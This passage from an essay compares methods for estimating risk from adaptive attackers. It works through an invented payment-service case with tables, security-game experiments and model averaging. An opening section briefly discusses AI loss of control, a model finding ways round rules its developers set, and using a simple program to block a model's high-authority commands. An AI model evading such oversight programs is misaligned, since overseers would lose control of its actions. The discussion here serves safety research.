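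Touzet and colleagues acknowledge that current AI systems can't meet such a standard. Nuclear engineers can choose a limited set of severe accidents and use physical laws to calculate what the plant will do. No stable list of accidents exists for a general-purpose model, and the model may also find ways round a rule that its developers thought was well defined. Developers also can't safely stage a real loss of control to test their protections. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for research into provably safe AI systems and into methods for understanding existing models.

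No proof can establish that a risk is exactly zero. The doubt that Ord and colleagues raised about calculated risks also applies to proofs, because a proof without a mistake can still rest on a false assumption. A proof is valuable because critics can see exactly which assumptions to challenge.

Small systems are also easier to prove things about than large ones. Goemans and colleagues mention work by Bloomfield and Rushby on using simpler systems to oversee and safeguard AI. For example, a developer might prove that a short program blocks every command above a certain level of authority, without understanding the model that issues the commands. The proof would apply to any command that reached the program, however unexpected. The developer would still have to show that the model cannot send commands any other way.

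## The methods applied to the same case

The methods are easiest to compare when they all estimate the same risk. In this invented case, a company's online payment service faces one attack a year, in which the attacker makes a single attempt by a single route. The company's analysts have listed five routes. Each succeeds with probability 0.10 before the company hardens it and 0.02 afterwards. Two other routes, which nobody at the company has thought of, succeed with probability 0.10 both before and after the hardening.

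Before the hardening, all seven routes are equally good, so the risk is 0.10 a year whatever the attacker knows. Afterwards it depends on how he chooses. If he picks one of the seven at random, the risk is

(5 × 0.02 + 2 × 0.10)/7 ≈ 0.043.

If he finds the unlisted routes and uses one of them, the risk is still 0.10 and the company has gained nothing.

| Method | Before hardening | After hardening | Apparent reduction |
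|---|---|---|---|
| List only | 0.10 | 0.02 | 80% |
| Catch-all, fixed at 2/7 of attacks | 0.10 | 0.043 | 57% |
| Expert multiplier of 1.2 | 0.12 | 0.024 | 80% |
| Game over the listed routes | 0.10 | 0.02 | 80% |
| Game with an unlisted move, found half the time | 0.10 | 0.06 | 40% |
| Bound from a shared final step | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0% |
| Bound without such a step | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| *True risk, random choice* | 0.10 | 0.043 | 57% |
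| *True risk, best route* | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0% |

Analysts using the catch-all start with correct figures. They know from the pooled records of similar services that 2/7 of past attacks used unlisted routes and that a tenth of those attacks succeeded. They keep both figures after the hardening, which is right only if attackers still choose routes at random.

The multiplier is too high at first because the experts add the unlisted risk to the listed risk. An attacker with one attempt can only use an unlisted route instead of a listed one, so the unlisted routes add no risk while all seven routes are equally good. After the hardening, the multiplier is too low because the correction shrinks with the listed risk.

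The game over the listed routes gives the same answer as the list because the company hardened all five routes equally. If it had left one at 0.10, the average over the list would be 0.036, while the game would give 0.10. Modelling the attacker's choice can therefore reveal a listed route that the company neglected, but not a route missing from the list.

The bound is 0.30 because all seven routes end with a transfer of money out of the service, and a separate check stops at least 70% of fraudulent transfers. Without that check, the company could be sure only that the risk is no higher than 1.

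### Four questions about each method

The next table compares the methods on four questions: whether the estimate stays up when the company hardens the listed routes, what must be complete instead of the list, what evidence could check the estimate, and which decision it suits. For the first question, the table gives the estimate that would remain if the company closed every listed route.

| Method | Estimate with listed routes closed | What must be complete | Evidence that could check it | Decision it suits |
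|---|---|---|---|---|
| List only | 0 | The list itself | Incidents sorted against a sealed list | Refusing a system already over the limit |
| Fixed catch-all | 0.029 | The record of where attackers go | Routes used after hardening | Reporting uncertainty |
| Multiplier | 0 | The experts' sense of what is missing | A second team's successes | Reporting uncertainty while defences stay the same |
| Game, listed routes | 0 | The attacker's options | Attackers' choices among listed routes | Allocating money among listed routes |
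| Game, unlisted move | 0.05 | The estimate of what a search can find | Red-team searches | Allocating money between listed routes and general measures |
| Bound, shared step | 0.30 | Knowledge of ways round the step | Attempts to go round it | Setting a threshold |
| Bound, no shared step | 1 | Nothing | None needed | None |

The last bound is the only one that doesn't require anything to be complete, but it is useless. Of the others, the bound with a shared step has the narrowest requirement, which covers only one check. Guikema and Aven (2010) point out in *Assessing risk from intelligent attacks* that the probabilities of attack depend on the measures the defender takes, so the catch-all's record can include every past attack and still describe the wrong conditions.

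Checking the total risk directly would be very slow. The chance of ten years without a successful attack is 82% if the yearly risk is 0.02 and 54% if it is 0.06, so observing this would multiply the odds in favour of the lower figure by only 1.5. Sorting attempts by route is faster because failed attacks count too. If the 2/7 share is reliable, about 40 attacks after the hardening would usually be enough to detect a rise in that share to one half. Forty similar services could record that many in a year, provided they could tell which route each attacker used.

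Evidence about the shared step is less symmetrical, because a single theft that bypassed the transfer check would show that the bound is wrong, while a hundred that passed through it would still leave some doubt about whether the next one will.

### Changing the attacker's chance of finding a gap

Let q again be the probability that the attacker finds an unlisted route. In this case the true risk after the hardening is

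R = 0.02 + 0.08q,

which runs from 0.02 if he never finds one to 0.10 if he always does. The estimate closest to the truth changes three times as q rises.

| Chance of finding a gap, q | True risk | Closest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2.5% | 0.020 to 0.022 | List only, or game over listed routes |
| 2.5% to 17% | 0.022 to 0.033 | Multiplier |
| 17% to 39% | 0.033 to 0.051 | Fixed catch-all |
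| Above 39% | 0.051 to 0.10 | Game with an unlisted move |

The multiplier does best in the second row by luck, because nothing in the method connects a 20% correction with an attacker who finds a gap between 2.5% and 17% of the time. The game in the last row is also exact only at q = 50%, but the company can change q when it learns more about its attackers. An error of ten percentage points in q would make the estimate wrong by 0.008.

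A simple model of search gives some idea of which row to expect. Suppose the attacker examines k of the seven routes at random and uses the best. With k = 1, he is choosing a route at random, so he has a 29% chance of finding an unlisted one, and the catch-all is exactly right. With k = 2, the chance rises to 52% and the risk is 0.062. With k = 3, the chance is 71% and the risk is 0.077. The game therefore gives a better estimate than the catch-all once the attacker examines at least two routes.

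### Setting a limit and spending a budget

An estimate can be wrong and still lead to the right decision. Suppose a regulator accepts a yearly risk of up to 0.05. The hardened service's true risk is above that limit whenever q exceeds 37.5%. The list, the catch-all, the multiplier and the game over listed routes all put its risk below the limit, whatever q is. The game with an unlisted move puts it above the limit, which is a mistake if attackers find gaps only 20% of the time.

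Under the bound, the regulator would also refuse until the transfer check let through no more than 5% of fraudulent transfers. This standard is demanding, but an approval based on it would hold at every value of q, and even if the unlisted routes turned out to be much better than 0.10. A bound is therefore suitable for a threshold where approving a dangerous system would be far worse than delaying a safe one.

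Budget decisions require a different calculation. Suppose the company has not yet hardened anything and can afford only one of two measures. It can harden the five listed routes as before, or improve the transfer check so that half as many fraudulent transfers get through. The second measure halves the success rate of all seven routes, to 0.05.

| Method | Risk after hardening listed routes | Risk after improving the check | Measure it favours |
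|---|---|---|---|
| List only, or game over listed routes | 0.02 | 0.05 | Hardening |
| Fixed catch-all | 0.043 | 0.05 | Hardening |
| Multiplier | 0.024 | 0.06 | Hardening |
| Game with an unlisted move | 0.06 | 0.05 | Improved check |
| Bound from the shared step | 0.30 | 0.15 | Improved check |

The improved check is better only if q is above 37.5%, but the bound favours it whatever q is, because hardening the listed routes never changes the bound. If attackers hardly ever found gaps, a company that allocated its budget by the bound would accept a risk of 0.05 when it could have had 0.02. The game can favour either measure, depending on q, so it suits allocation better than the bound does.

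Askeland, Flage and Guikema (2021) made a similar comparison in *Assessing the risk reducing effect of measures against intelligent attacks*, applying four approaches to the theft of paintings from an art museum: screening that ignores the probability of an attack, probabilistic risk analysis, game theory, and a partly qualitative approach that draws attention to weak knowledge and possible surprises. The basic assumptions of each approach influenced its conclusions about protective measures. They suggest using the last approach to examine the assumptions behind the other three, so that decision-makers can see how well each is justified.

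Whether a risk comes from chance or from an adversary also affects how widely to spread a budget. Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, worked out the best way to divide a limited budget among sites in each case. If the risk comes from chance, the defender should concentrate the money on the sites where it achieves the most, but if she faces an adversary, she should spread it to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable sites. Both approaches differ from the common practice of dividing the money in proportion to the risk.

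Suppose the budget for the payment service is enough to cut the success rates of the five listed routes by a total of 20 percentage points. One plan cuts two routes to 2% and a third to 6%, leaving the other two at 10%. Another plan cuts all five to 6%. Both plans bring the average over the list to 6%, but an attacker who chooses the best listed route succeeds 10% of the time under the first plan and 6% under the second. Neither plan affects the two unlisted routes.

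### Tests against people who adapt

Researchers have tried some of these methods on people who play the attacker in simple security games. Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, compared three ways of placing guards. One algorithm assumes a perfectly rational attacker. A robust algorithm does without a model of human decisions, and ensures that when the attacker departs from his best choice, the defender loses no more than he does. The third uses a model fitted to earlier players' choices. In that model, the probability of an attack on target t is proportional to

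exp(w₁x_t + w₂R_t + w₃P_t),

where x_t is the chance that a guard covers the target, R_t is the reward for success and P_t is the penalty for getting caught, a negative number. The fitted weights were −9.85, 0.37 and 0.15. Raising the chance of a guard by ten percentage points therefore cuts a target's odds of attack, relative to any other target, to about 37% of what they were. It would take 2.7 extra points of reward to restore them.

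In a game with eight targets and three guards, the fitted model did significantly better than the robust algorithm on 13 of 22 sets of payoffs and significantly worse on one. When the attackers were 27 current and former members of an elite Israeli intelligence unit, it did significantly better on six sets and significantly worse on three. Against these attackers, it also did better on all 22 sets than the algorithm that assumes perfectly rational attackers. In a game with 24 targets, the fitted model did better than the robust algorithm on eight sets and worse on three when it used the weights from the smaller game. After the researchers refitted the weights to the larger game, it did better on 11 and worse on one.

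A defender with good data on how attackers choose therefore does worse by being cautious. But these were one-off games, and if a defender keeps changing her defences, her data may no longer apply. Kar, Fang and colleagues (2015) tested this over five rounds in *A Game of Thrones*. Participants played poachers who picked one of 25 cells in a park where nine rangers patrolled. In each setting, an average of about 38 people completed all five rounds, which took a little over two weeks. The defender had no data in the first round, so she used maximin, the patrol plan with the least bad worst case. In later rounds she based her plans on models fitted to the earlier attacks.

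In the second round, every established model did significantly worse than maximin. On one layout of the park, the simplest model gave the defender an average score of −5.26, against −0.18 for maximin. On another, the same model needed all five rounds to make up its early losses, and the rest never did. Kar and colleagues conclude that the defender had enough data, but that it covered attackers' responses to too few levels of protection. The payment company would have the same problem, because its records show how attackers choose when every route succeeds 10% of the time, and it needs to know how they choose when five of the routes succeed 2% of the time.

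One of the models that did worse than maximin already combined a fitted model with a worst case. The defender drew up a set of attacker types from previous rounds and prepared for the one that would hurt her most. This model later did better than maximin on one layout, but preparing for the worst of the types she has already met gives the defender little protection when attackers change what they do.

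The exception was SHARP, a new model that Kar and colleagues designed around how attackers adapt. About 75% of the attackers who had succeeded chose a similar target in the next round, compared with 52% of those who had failed. SHARP uses this pattern, but gives it only a quarter of its full weight after the first round and full weight only before the last. A version without the discount did significantly worse. SHARP's early advantage over maximin could be small. In the second round on the first of those layouts, SHARP scored −0.10 and maximin scored −0.18. Much of SHARP's early benefit came from relying less on a single round of data.

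Exact game solutions can also fail when the attacker sees the defences imperfectly. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (2019) simulates security games with random payoffs and five options for each side, in which the attacker infers the defender's strategy from a limited number of observations. In the simulations, the standard optimum performed far worse on average than strategies that allow for the attacker's errors, even when he had very many observations. An exact optimum often leaves the attacker almost indifferent between two targets, so a slight misjudgment can lead him to attack the one where he does more damage.

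In all these games the defender knew every target, so the results show how attackers choose among listed options. Researchers could adapt the poaching game by removing five of the 25 cells from the defender's map while still showing all 25 to the poachers. The share of attacks on those five cells in each round would show how quickly poachers move to them as the rest of the park becomes better protected.

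### A bound for the limit, a game for the budget

The payment company could use a bound and a game together. Suppose the regulator requires the bound to be at most 0.15 and the estimate from the game with an unlisted move, taking q as one half, to be at most 0.04.

| Measures taken | Bound | Game estimate | Meets both conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harden listed routes | 0.30 | 0.06 | No |
| Improve the check | 0.15 | 0.05 | No |
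| Both | 0.15 | 0.03 | Yes |

The company cannot pass by working only on its list. Even if it closed all five listed routes completely, the game would still give 0.05 and the bound 0.30. The improved check alone also leaves the estimate too high, so the company still has to work on the list.

The two conditions also protect against different mistakes. The game's estimate is too low if unlisted routes succeed more than 10% of the time. The bound allows for this, because even an attacker who always reached the transfer check would get past the improved version only 15% of the time. But the game gives the company a reason to keep hardening its listed routes, and the bound does not. Both figures are wrong if an attacker can take the money without making a transfer.

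Published combinations mostly use a worst case to handle uncertainty about the attacker's aims and beliefs. *Robustness for Adversarial Risk Analysis* (Ríos Insua, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2016) sets out a sequence of steps.

1. The analyst solves the ordinary game, then varies the attacker's assumed utilities and probabilities within a plausible range. If the best defence hardly changes, she can use it.
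2. If it does change, she moves to adversarial risk analysis and repeats the test on its distribution of possible attackers.
3. If the answer is still unstable, she looks for more information. When she has used all there is, she chooses the defence with the smallest maximum regret and reports that the result is not robust.

Regret is how much worse the chosen defence turns out than the best available one would have. Suppose the payment company can afford only one measure and does not know q. If it hardens the listed routes and every attacker finds a gap, the risk is 0.10 when it could have been 0.05, a regret of 0.05. If it improves the check and no attacker finds a gap, the risk is 0.05 when it could have been 0.02, a regret of 0.03. The second regret is smaller, so the company would improve the check.

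The choice of rule matters when the company knows a little more. Suppose it can rule out any q above 60%. Hardening the listed routes then leads to a risk of 0.068 at worst, compared with 0.05 for improving the check, so a company that minimises the worst case would still improve the check. But the maximum regret from hardening is now only 0.018, compared with 0.03 for the check, so a company that minimises regret would harden the routes. A company that minimises the worst case would switch to hardening only if it could rule out any q above 37.5%, while one that minimises regret would switch if it could rule out any q above 75%.

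*Robust Adversarial Risk Analysis* combines the two approaches more closely. It starts from level-k reasoning, in which each player thinks only a limited number of steps ahead about what the other will do. As Ríos Insua and colleagues describe it, the attacker sees the defence imperfectly. The analyst sets upper and lower limits on the uncertain inputs and prepares for the worst combination.

Neither procedure adds missing routes, so the payment company would have to add the unlisted move before testing, with ranges for q and for how often the move succeeds.

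### Why averaging does not fill the gap

Analysts who doubt each of several models can combine their predictions. *Using plural modeling for predicting decisions made by adaptive adversaries* (Buede, Mahoney and colleagues, 2012) proposed a way to do this for models of terrorists' decisions. Ezell, who had defended expert probabilities in the bioterrorism dispute, was a co-author. The models cover who the adversary is, what resources he has, what he knows about the government's countermeasures and how he makes decisions. Combining them is useful where analysts disagree about these questions, but all of the models can omit the same attack.

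The standard statistical method, Bayesian model averaging, weights each model by its probability given the data. *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (2017) explains that this is the best approach if the candidates together cover the truth and the initial probabilities are correct. It describes three situations: the true model is among the candidates (M-closed), it exists outside them (M-complete), or analysts know that it is not among them but cannot write it down (M-open). A company that expects unlisted routes is in the M-open situation. *A General Framework For Frequentist Model Averaging* (2018) notes that the averaged estimate is biased when the true model is missing.

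The size of the bias is easy to see if each model's error has two parts:

estimate = true risk + error shared by all the models + error of that model alone.

Averaging reduces only the last part. Suppose ten teams independently estimate the payment company's risk after the hardening, all using the five listed routes. Their estimates average 0.02, with a standard deviation of 0.005, so the 95% interval for the average runs from about 0.017 to 0.023. If attackers find a gap half the time, the true risk is 0.06. Using forty teams would halve the width of the interval, but the average would still be about 0.04 too low.

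Climate scientists have studied this problem closely because their models share so much. *On constraining projections of future climate using observations and simulations* (2017) separates differences between models from errors common to all of them, which arise because every model relies on the same limited knowledge and faces similar technical constraints. In *CMIP3 ensemble spread, model similarity, and climate prediction uncertainty* (2009), Jewson and Hawkins judge that the spread of one widely used set of climate models most likely understates the real uncertainty, partly because the groups that built the models had exchanged methods and results for years.

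Adding one better model to an average helps less than it should if the other models are near-copies of each other. *Quantifying the Quark Gluon Plasma* (2021), a nuclear physics paper, considers an average over one distinctive model and nine almost identical ones. In the payment case, suppose nine models use the five listed routes and give 0.02, while one includes the unlisted move and gives 0.06. With equal weights, the average is 0.024, the same as with the expert multiplier. Counting the nine as a single model would raise the average to 0.04, so the result depends heavily on whether someone has checked how the models are related.

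An average may nevertheless have a good record. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) explains that averaged climate models can look more accurate than individual ones because of simple algebra. The squared error of an average equals the average squared error of the models minus the variance of their estimates, so it is never larger than the models' average squared error. Suppose the true risk is 0.10 and two models estimate it at 0.02 and 0.06. Their squared errors are 0.0064 and 0.0016, which average 0.0040. The averaged estimate, 0.04, has a smaller squared error of 0.0036, even though both models underestimate the risk and the second is closer to the truth than the average is.

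*Coping with Inductive Risk* also describes a proposal to keep several credible models separate and choose a policy knowing that any of them may be correct. The payment company would therefore report three figures: 0.02 if attackers find no gap, 0.10 if they always find one of the two unlisted routes, and up to 0.30 if some other unlisted route is better still. A single figure of 0.04 would hide that most of this range depends on how well attackers search, which the company could pay a red team to measure.
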